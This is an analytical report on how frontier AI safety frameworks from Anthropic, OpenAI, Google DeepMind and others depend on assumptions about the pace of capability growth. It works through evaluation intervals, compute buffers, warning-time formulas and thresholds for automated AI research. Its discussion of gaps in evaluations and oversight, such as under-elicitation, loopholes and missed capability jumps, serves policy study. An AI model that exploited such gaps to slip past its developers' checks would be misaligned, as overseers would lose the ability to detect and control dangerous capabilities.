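# Assumptions about capability timelines in frontier AI safety frameworks

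## How safety frameworks depend on the pace of AI progress

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds highly capable AI models describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it will put in place before training or releasing a model that has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such frameworks. Four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea.

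Most of these documents deal with a few severe dangers: help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, help with large cyberattacks, and automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do or greatly speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Few of these abilities existed when developers began writing the documents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the largest American developers belong, explains in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that developers assess these risks with future systems in mind, on the assumption that capabilities will keep advancing. Developers mostly express how fast they expect that advance to be indirectly, through the intervals, margins and definitions in their rules.

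### The if-then rule

Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, describes the core of a framework as an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and holds the model back until it does. Such a commitment is attractive because nobody has to agree on when X will arrive. An earlier Carnegie primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), starts from the possibility that capabilities will change quickly and in ways that are hard to predict, and from the wish to prepare for this without needlessly slowing the technology.

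Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, is an unusually complete example. It begins with a capability threshold, a specified level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. For weapons of mass destruction, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with an undergraduate science education make and use them.

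Anthropic then began its evaluation by checking whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full. If it was, staff had to map the ways an attacker might use it, run tests showing that it lacked the necessary skills, and try to draw those skills out with the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also had to make informal forecasts of how far the scores would rise before the next round of testing. Anthropic used all of this to make a rule-out judgement, deciding whether the evidence was strong enough to say that the model had not reached the threshold. If Anthropic could not show that the model fell well short, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

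If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply its "ASL-3" safeguards. These combined defences against persistent attempts at misuse with security good enough to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once the safeguards were approved and a further check showed that the next threshold was still far off, Anthropic could release the model and go on training better ones. Without the safeguards, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, replace the model with a weaker one. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until the security standard was in force.

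### Why the warning has to come early

Safeguards take time to build and test, so a company's ability to follow the rule depends on the pace of AI progress, even though the rule itself applies at any pace. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, and the standard included plans for independent audits and for outside experts to try to break in. A company cannot hire and organise on that scale in the week after a bad test result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives lead time as a reason for setting thresholds before development begins.

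So the developer needs an alarm that goes off before the threshold, by at least the lead time. How much warning it gets depends on the safety buffer, which is the margin between the ability that sets off the alarm and the threshold itself, and on the evaluation interval, the gap between full assessments. In the worst case a model passes the alarm point the day after a test. Nobody notices until the next one, by which time a whole interval has gone out of the buffer. The tests take time as well (Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month). In months, then:

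warning time = safety buffer − evaluation interval − testing time

The rule works as designed only if the buffer, minus the interval between tests and the time each round takes, is at least as long as the time needed to build safeguards. Suppose the buffer is worth ten months, tests come every six months, and each round takes one month. The developer then has three months to build its safeguards. If they take nine, the model reaches the threshold six months before they are ready.

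A developer that will actually pause needs less warning, because it can wait at the threshold until its safeguards are ready. In its first RSP, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. On 30 November 2026, the company took a similar step by pausing the general release of new advanced models. The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), which draws on *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei.

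But stopping makes up only for missing lead time. It does not solve the problem of the evaluation interval, because a developer may not know that its model has crossed a threshold until the next test, and people may be using the model or trying to steal it in the meantime. A long stop is also expensive, especially if competitors continue. For both reasons, even a developer that intends to keep its promise to stop has good reason to prefer advance warning.

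### Where a timeline assumption can sit

A timeline assumption is anything in a framework that holds only if capabilities arrive at a certain pace. Such assumptions can appear in at least six places in a framework. This classification is original to this report, and developers do not divide their policies this way.

A dated forecast states that models will or will not have some ability by a given time. It is the easiest kind of assumption to recognise and to check afterwards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP called for forecasts only as far as the next round of testing. Anthropic described them as informal estimates that it hoped to make reliable enough for judgements about risk. Meta's approach in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is looser. The company picks a "reference class" of comparable models, both its own and others', and uses their results to anticipate what a new model will be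 able to do.

Evaluation intervals and safety buffers assume a rate of AI progress. Developers defined them largely in terms of training compute in the first frameworks, written in 2023 and 2024. By 2025, Anthropic required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (explained below) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques, whichever came first. A six-month interval assumes that nothing decisive will happen in that time. Anthropic also included a safety margin in case customers or thieves improved a model in the months after testing, but conceded that the size of such improvements was very hard to estimate.

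A threshold's baseline is the past period, the tools or the rate of progress against which it measures change. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, every improvement since 2021 counts, and ordinary progress will eventually bring models to the threshold. Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with whatever tools are available now, so their baseline changes as the field advances. If all developers advance together, no single model may ever exceed the others by enough to reach the threshold, even as the total danger grows. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also notes that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals have weaker safeguards. Some thresholds for automated AI R&D use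 a rate of progress as their baseline. One of Anthropic's was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute, which is hard to judge until someone specifies the normal rate.

Lead time is also an assumption, but it concerns engineering and hiring more than models. In 2025, Anthropic considered its safeguards achievable with enough investment and advance planning.

Finally, frameworks depend on the pace of progress through their revision cycles. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. It expected such models to need "ASL-4" safeguards but had not yet specified them. It committed to doing so before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold, so faster progress would leave it less time to write them. Under OpenAI's framework, development would halt if a model reached the "Critical"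 level before the company had specified adequate safeguards. More generally, a developer that reviews its framework once a year assumes that the thresholds and tests will stay adequate for a year.

### Turning a compute margin into months

A developer that states a margin in effective compute does not specify how long the margin will last. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute adjusts compute for better algorithms, so that equal amounts should give roughly equal capability. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on the relevant tasks equal to what the company would have achieved by training the baseline model with K times the compute. If a team learns to reach the same score with half the compute, its next training run of the same size will have twice the effective compute.

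Suppose effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year. After *t* years it has grown *g^t*-fold, so a margin of *B* runs out when *g^t = B*. Taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln(*B*) / ln(*g*)

with *t* in years. Take ninefold growth as an illustration, which a developer would get by tripling both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms within a year. A fourfold margin lasts ln(4)/ln(9) = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. A sixfold margin lasts about 9.8 months. At 81-fold growth both times halve, because 81 is 9 squared and its logarithm is twice as large.

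| Margin in effective compute | Growth of 9× a year | Growth of 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6× | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 1.5× (a 6× buffer less a 4× interval) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The bottom row shows the worst case from the warning-time calculation above. Subtracting one time from another means dividing one margin by the other, so the remaining margin is only six divided by four, or 1.5. A month of testing uses up nearly half of the remaining 2.2 months at ninefold growth, and nearly all of the remaining time at 81-fold growth. To get the original 7.6 months under the faster growth, a developer would have to square its margin, from fourfold to sixteenfold.

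The formula is also useful for rules that combine a compute threshold with a time limit. Anthropic's two triggers, a fourfold increase or six months, are reached at the same time if effective compute grows sixteenfold a year. If growth is slower, the six-month limit is reached first. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, with computing power as a possible indicator. The sixfold clause would matter only if growth exceeded 1,296-fold a year, so Naver's rule is in effect quarterly.

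All of this assumes that capabilities grow smoothly with compute, which they may not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its misalignment assessment. If a model jumps from well below the alarm point to above the threshold, no buffer provides warning. The formula also leaves out gains made after training. Better prompts, fine-tuning and the software that lets a model act as an agent can all raise its abilities with little or no further training compute. Anthropic had no metric for these gains, so it accounted for them in calendar time through the six-month clause.

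The growth factor *g* may also change. If AI systems take over AI research, *g* rises, and a margin based on last year's growth runs out early. The Frontier Model Forum warns that rapid self-improvement could compress the time available to deal with other risks. *g* is also hard to measure. Anthropic called tracking effective compute an open research question and said that it might replace the metric. Other researchers gauge the pace by what models can do, for instance by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate.

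### What twelve companies had written down

METR compared the published policies of twelve companies and recorded which elements each contained. Four of the elements in the 9 December 2025 version of the comparison relate directly to timing.

| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation frequency | 9 of 12 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Condition for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
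| Condition for halting development | 8 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Rule for updating the policy | 12 of 12 | none |

These totals make the commitments look firmer than they are, because METR records whether a clause exists without rating its strength. Of the nine companies with an evaluation frequency, only Anthropic, Naver and Microsoft give an interval in months, and Microsoft's six-monthly check is a preliminary one to decide whether a deeper assessment is needed. The other six tie testing to events. Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first external release and again after a material increase in performance. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose to introduce a full system of evaluations once its models reached 50 percent on a public coding benchmark. An advantage of tying tests to events is that testing speeds up automatically when releases do. It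 is weaker at catching many small improvements that add up, since none of them looks material by itself.

The halting conditions vary just as much. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. METR says Google DeepMind also has both kinds of halting condition, but the passages it quotes give examples of when the company would consider a risk acceptable and contain no explicit promise to halt. Five companies say how often they will consider updates to their frameworks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon promise a review at least once a year. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, promises an annual external review, and Microsoft promises a discussion every six months. The remaining seven promise or allow for revision without saying when.

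Several of the policies have changed in the year since METR compared them. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February, and by December its policy page listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is structured differently, and its main parts include a Frontier Safety Roadmap and recurring Risk Reports. Meta has renamed and rewritten its framework, and now commits to reviewing it at least once a year and to expediting updates if it sees an unprecedentedly rapid rise in the relevant capabilities.

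OpenAI is still changing its safety rules. In May 2026 it added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with new laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By 18 August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It is working on a framework to codify this practice.

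## 2023 to 2024: evaluation intervals and buffers set in training compute

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its RSP on 19 September 2023. Language models at the time were essentially chat interfaces, as the company recalled in 2026. It based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover germs that exist today, the levels above ASL-2 were for models that nobody had yet built.

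Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable, or offer too little beyond a search engine, to raise the risk much. Anthropic did not know how much larger a model would have to be to become dangerous, but it saw a real risk that the next generation would qualify for ASL-3, and it thought the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two". That was roughly right, since it activated its first ASL-3 safeguards twenty months later, in May 2025. It expressed most of its other assumptions about pace as multiples of effective compute.

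### Anthropic's fourfold interval and sixfold buffer

Anthropic worried that a company trying to stop just short of a threshold can easily go past it, because developers train models in discrete sizes and a serious evaluation takes time. It therefore promised to test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

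Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer in training compute. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, training could continue while the evaluators worked. If the plan worked, Anthropic would have a model that had just triggered the tests but was still slightly below the dangerous level of capability, and would pause there until its safeguards were ready. If a model overshot that level anyway, staff would lock down its weights at once and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

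A multiple of compute is a sensible unit if ability rises smoothly with compute. Researchers had found that a language model's prediction error falls by a roughly constant percentage each time its training compute grows by a constant factor. Anthropic planned to track effective compute with curves of this kind. Around the time of the UK's AI safety summit in late 2023, it said its policy was to test at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve. On this view, each fourfold increase in compute should raise ability by a similar amount, so a fixed multiple gives a fixed amount of warning.

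Even if effective compute grows steadily and prediction error falls smoothly, abilities such as planning a cyberattack may not improve smoothly. Anthropic suggested that higher levels might need a test at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer.

Only the alarm for autonomous self-replication had a numerical threshold. Anthropic planned to use tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to a web framework or fine-tuning an open-source model to contain a hidden backdoor. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the alarm went off if it passed at least half the tasks. This test was sensitive, since a model that succeeded on 7 percent of its attempts would pass about half the tasks if they were all equally hard (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Anthropic chose the 50 percent threshold to implement the safety buffer, but gave no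 calculation connecting it to the buffer's factor of six.

### OpenAI's forecasts and Google DeepMind's early warnings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, committed the company to evaluating its models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after every major algorithmic breakthrough. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised testing at every doubling and pointed out that Anthropic had committed to testing only at every second doubling.

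OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of setting a numerical safety buffer. Because it expected some protections, such as hardened security, to need lead time, it promised to research how dangerous capabilities grow with scale and to report monthly to its leadership and board. Under its rules, restrictions could begin either when a model reached a risk level or when OpenAI forecast that it would. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach "Critical" cyberattack ability within six months. OpenAI then halts the model's development until protections are in place.

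OpenAI tied a forecast to a decision more directly than either of the other two companies, but it did not specify how far ahead the forecast had to look or how likely the outcome had to be. So two careful forecasters could apply the rule to the same evidence and disagree about whether to stop.

Google DeepMind had the longest compute interval. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design "early warning evaluations" that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level (its term for a capability threshold).

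So the buffer was at least as large as the interval, but Google DeepMind did not promise to make it any larger. A model that fell just short of triggering the alarm in one round could reach the threshold as the next round came due. Google DeepMind would then know in time to stop, but it might have to stop before it had time to build safeguards. However, it said it would pause development or deployment, or add further checks, if a model triggered the alarm before the safeguards were ready.

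*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the risks it covers as beyond the reach of present-day models. Google DeepMind planned to have the framework in operation by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize". It also intended to start forecasting when models would reach each critical capability level. Its researchers had already collected predictions from expert forecasters and studied ways to tell how close a model is to succeeding at a task it currently fails.

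| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute interval | 4× | 2× | 6× |
| Calendar interval | 3 months | Monthly reports, no fixed interval for tests | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Safety buffer | 6× | No number | At least 6×, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Forecasts | Before each training run, for information only | Could trigger restrictions | Planned |

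### The intervals in months

None of the three companies published a growth rate with its intervals. Anthropic supplied one a year later, in a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), because it needed a normal rate of progress for a new threshold on AI research. It estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and May 2024, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year. It informally guessed that improvements made after training contributed another factor of 3. Together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year, or 11.8-fold without the guess. The formula *t* = ln(*B*) / ln(*g*) converts a multiple *B* into a time *t* in years at annual growth *g*, as follows.

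| Multiple of effective compute | At 11.8× a year | At 35× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI's interval) | 3.4 months | 2.3 months |
| 4× (Anthropic's interval) | 6.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 6× (Google DeepMind's interval, Anthropic's buffer) | 8.7 months | 6.0 months |

Anthropic and OpenAI would have tested at more similar intervals than Mowshowitz's comparison of doublings suggests. At either growth rate, Anthropic would reach its three-month limit well before its fourfold trigger, so both companies would have tested roughly every two to three and a half months. At 35-fold annual growth, Anthropic's sixfold buffer would also last almost exactly six months, the same period as in OpenAI's cyberattack scenario.

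These are averages, but developers add compute in large training runs. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at constant speed and ends with sixteen times the effective compute of the last model tested. It reaches four times that compute after 25 days, when the next test starts, and six times after 37.5 days. If the last model fell just short of the alarm point, the new model becomes dangerous at about six times, 12.5 days after the test starts. If testing took a month, Anthropic would have learned of the danger more than two weeks too late, unless it paused the run to wait for the results.

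A test partway through a training run is also harder to interpret. Anthropic warned that an unfinished model may perform below its potential because its fine-tuning is incomplete, and committed to compensating by doing some fine-tuning before these tests.

### Defining each level on reaching the one below

Anthropic wrote its policy in stages because it thought definitions written in 2023 for much more capable models would almost certainly not last. That year it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, and it promised to define ASL-4 capabilities and the tests for them before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In practice, that meant before it continued any training run that had triggered the ASL-3 evaluations. It would define ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model, and so on.

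Anthropic had to stop training if it had not yet defined the next safety level, but safeguards can take much longer to prepare than definitions. Its early guess was that ASL-4 security would have to make theft prohibitively costly even for governments, which would probably require new research and "multiple years of advance planning". If serious work began only at the ASL-3 alarm, Anthropic would have to pause for years unless models took that long to advance from ASL-3 to ASL-4. At 35-fold annual growth, effective compute would increase 1,225-fold in two years. Anthropic published its guess so that preparations could start early, but warned that the final version would probably look quite different.

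In March 2025, according to its policy page, Anthropic added capability thresholds that require safeguards beyond ASL-3. It did so before activating ASL-3, so it had at least described the next dangerous abilities in time.

### What Anthropic found after a year

Anthropic was already working on a new version of its policy when it published *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* in May 2024. It released version 2.0 on 15 October, with a review of how well it had kept to the old one. Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Staff had used the extra days to improve elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Even so, some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

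Anthropic also admitted that, in one unnamed domain, it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic judged in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that all of these lapses posed minimal risk because its models were still far enough from the thresholds.

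The missing buffer is a much bigger problem than the three days, which hardly matter, because the buffer provides all of the warning time. To show that a test gives a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, evaluators need to know how test scores rise with effective compute and where on that curve the danger begins. They can measure the curve on existing models, but nobody has built a model that reaches the dangerous point.

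In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader noted that five tasks are too few to reliably detect a model that has reached the 50 percent mark. A model with an even chance of passing each task will pass two or fewer of the five half the time, and would go unnoticed in those rounds.

Anthropic considered the risk minimal for now because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future. In 2023 it had relied on the same smoothness to justify measuring advance warning in compute. If progress stopped being smooth, Anthropic would lose its justification both for its evaluation intervals and for not measuring the buffer.

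### The October 2024 revision and its critics

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold compute trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of future test scores. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or trigger far too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each version. Anthropic still hoped to set a precise buffer eventually, but it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough yet.

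In the LessWrong post, Zach Stein-Perlman considered the new schedule weaker than the old one. Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for now but would be uncomfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. Testing the final version of each model before release would be safer, though Stein-Perlman conceded that this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests.

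The rule also had a loophole, because Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. If it checked after five and a half months and then again two months later, the assessment would start six weeks late. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update saw no difference between the new rule and a promise to test at least every six months. Another commenter read the rule as setting when an assessment must start, whereas the old policy had implied a date by which it must end. An end date is awkward when nobody knows how long testing will take, which was presumably why Anthropic had missed its deadline by three days. Stein-Perlman accepted that the company intended to test at least every six months but wanted it to say so in writing.

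In remarks quoted in the same comments, a critic from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, objected more broadly. The critic had expected the policy to become more specific as the field matured, and believed that Anthropic was now asking people to trust it. Without numerical tests, the critic argued, Anthropic could change its criteria as its models improved. In reply, someone agreed that the new policy was vaguer but pointed out that the old one had never been very precise, since Anthropic had presented its five autonomy tasks as placeholders.

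Readers of a second LessWrong post, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), had much the same argument. One complained that the decision now rested with a chief executive who had a huge incentive to release models. Another replied that Anthropic had not fully specified any evaluation under the old policy either, which is a fair description of version 1.0. But outsiders can at least ask whether a model passed a published test, whereas when a company makes a positive case instead, they have to judge an argument written by the people who want to release the model.

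### Better tests against less warning

The cost of the longer interval can be estimated by pretending that the sixfold buffer still applied and allowing a month for testing.

| Worst-case warning with a 6× buffer | At 11.8× a year | At 35× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 (4× or 3 months) | 4.7 months | 2.0 months |
| Version 2.0 (4× or 6 months) | 1.7 months | 0.4 months |

The change shortened the warning time by between 1.7 and 3 months. The loss is smaller at 35-fold growth because the fourfold trigger comes first, after 4.7 months. To make up for this loss, the improved evaluations would have to trigger earlier by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.9 in effective compute.

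Better elicitation could plausibly achieve that. Anthropic counted a year of improvements after training as a threefold gain, so a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 is roughly half a year of such progress. Its evaluators may well have been missing that much. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, which Stein-Perlman quoted, Anthropic expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities and that more fine-tuning and better prompting could improve them considerably. An evaluation that is done on time but misses half of what a model can do may give less warning than a thorough one done three months later.

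But Anthropic published no measurement of what it gained from the extra time. Its main evidence was its own account of overstretched teams and its omission of some standard techniques, which is consistent with that account. It could also have kept a lighter test every three months and added a full one every six. The preliminary assessments in version 2.0 were close to this but had no fixed schedule. Gains from fine-tuning would not by themselves trigger a full assessment until six months had passed, unless the executive in charge of the policy ordered one.

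In October 2024 the trade was reasonable, because Anthropic's models were still far from the thresholds. The employee who replied to Stein-Perlman acknowledged significant under-elicitation in the latest round, but thought the model was far enough away that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken it across. At that distance, knowing roughly where a model stands matters more than a few months of warning. Those months matter much more close to a threshold, but version 2.0 had no rule that shortened the interval as a model approached one. It allowed the executive in charge to order extra assessments, or to hold further training below the usual fourfold increase if a model was just under a threshold, but required neither.

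Dropping the sixfold buffer probably reduced the actual warning time very little, since Anthropic had never been able to show that the buffer was there. But evaluators no longer had a required margin to design their tests around, and nobody outside the company could work out how much warning the policy was supposed to give.

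## Early 2025: thresholds defined by the speed of AI research

The warning times calculated so far all assume a growth rate from past years, which would no longer be a reliable guide if AI systems began to do a large share of AI research. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each wrote or revised thresholds for this case. All three compared the speed of AI progress with its speed in an earlier period.

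Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, even though such systems need not harm anyone directly, because they could cause rapid, unpredictable advances that outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought that automated AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. OpenAI had previously put self-improvement in a broad "Model Autonomy" category, alongside a model's ability to survive and copy itself. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made self-improvement a separate category because of the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

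### Why past growth stops being a guide

Google DeepMind's safety researchers use a standard economic model of research to explain what could change. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call the efficiency of AI software *A* and the research effort going into it *I*. The growth rate of *A* is

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^(−β) · *I*^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As long as people do the research, *I* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of computing power *c*. Software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research labour out of the same chips, so *I* = *cA* and

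growth rate = θ · *c*^λ · *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with every improvement. For example, if the difference is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 8.5 months, the third 6 months and the fourth 4.2. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the last. The growth rate is constant only if the two are equal.

There is little evidence on which is larger. Shah and colleagues rely on estimates by Erdil and colleagues of the ratio λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. For computer chess, where the data are best, the ratio was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value of 1 is quite possible. In four other fields, including computer vision, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model leaves out experiments, which need computing power as well as ideas, and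 this makes it too optimistic about the speed-up. However, it also holds computing power fixed, although developers add more every year. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for.

### Anthropic's test: two years of progress in one

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP, from October 2024, had a single threshold for AI research. A model could reach it either by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher or by causing a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic defined this acceleration as a year, observed or projected, in which the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew by as much as it would have in two years at the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at 35-fold a year, which gives 35², or 1,225-fold, over two years. The company rounded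 this to about 1,000.

Squaring the baseline also squares any error in it. Anthropic guessed a factor of 3 for improvements made after training. If the true factor were 2, the baseline would be 23.5 and the test would require 553-fold growth. If it were 4, the test would require about 2,200-fold growth, so careful people who disagree about this one guess could set triggers that differ by a factor of four. Anthropic would also have to measure the growth on the world's most capable model, which may belong to a competitor that publishes no figures.

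The definition covers the speed of progress but not its cause. A company that suddenly bought far more chips could make thousandfold progress in a year without AI doing any of the research. AI could also be doing most of the research in a year when chips were scarce, and total progress might look normal. The test is therefore a rather poor measure of what a model can do. It is a better measure of how much warning a developer has, because a fourfold margin lasts only 2.3 months at 1,225-fold annual growth, whatever the cause.

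Before testing for either ability, Anthropic planned to check whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Failing this check was enough to rule out the full threshold. The tasks were as long as those in Anthropic's 2023 test for self-replication, which had itself been a threshold. The company had since decided that abilities at that level did not require ASL-3 safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would start testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by then. This plan assumes a model that can do a day's programming is still some distance from replacing a junior researcher.

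On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic split the threshold in two:

| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerates the growth of effective compute | At least ASL-4 security, which should stop theft by governments, and probably a similar written case |

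The numbering implies that AI will automate junior researchers first and dramatically accelerate research later, but the order could be reversed. A model might double the pace of research by being extremely good at a few bottleneck tasks while still being unable to do anyone's whole job. Even in the expected order, the gap may be short, because a company that can automate one junior researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to take years of planning, so it would have to begin well before a model reached AI R&D-4 to be confident of finishing before AI R&D-5.

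In the same update, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is simpler, but Anthropic now has to consider the next dangers only when it upgrades its own safeguards. The wording of the acceleration test changed again in 2026.

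### Google DeepMind's test: from "2x" to "historical rates"

Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) already covered machine learning research and development (ML R&D) as one of four areas. Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, described two levels for it (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches "ML R&D uplift level 1" if it can be used, or has been used, to speed up AI progress substantially from its 2020–2024 rate, for example by doubling it. A model reaches "ML R&D autonomy level 1" if it can fully automate AI research and development at a cost competitive with that of people using AI tools.

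On a security scale from RAND, a research institute, the company recommended level 3 for the lower threshold and level 4 for the higher one. It expected these recommendations to work only if the whole field followed them. It was also still researching what other measures an acceleration might require, because better security does not help society keep up when new capabilities arrive faster.

Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, has a vaguer test for acceleration. A model now reaches the lower level if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially "from historical rates". Google DeepMind removed doubling as an example of a substantial speedup and 2020 to 2024 as the baseline. Without fixed years, the baseline can move. If the rate of progress rises by a third every year, it more than doubles in three years, but someone who compares each year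 only with the one before may never see a substantial change.

The words "can be" matter even more. Under version 2.0, a model reached the level as soon as it was able to cause the acceleration, which the company could in principle test for. Under version 3.0, the acceleration must already have happened. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into researchers' daily work, and a test of one model in isolation could miss that. It also does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own speed-up is good evidence of what its models make possible. For these reasons, it may use internal measures of progress both to judge whether a model has reached the level and to set the alarm point before it. An alarm based on a small measured speed-up would restore some of the warning that the new wording removes, but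 the framework does not specify how small.

The higher level became more concrete and now covers a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews for these levels to large-scale use inside the company, which makes sense because the danger would start there. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from April 2026, combined ML R&D with the risk of misaligned models.

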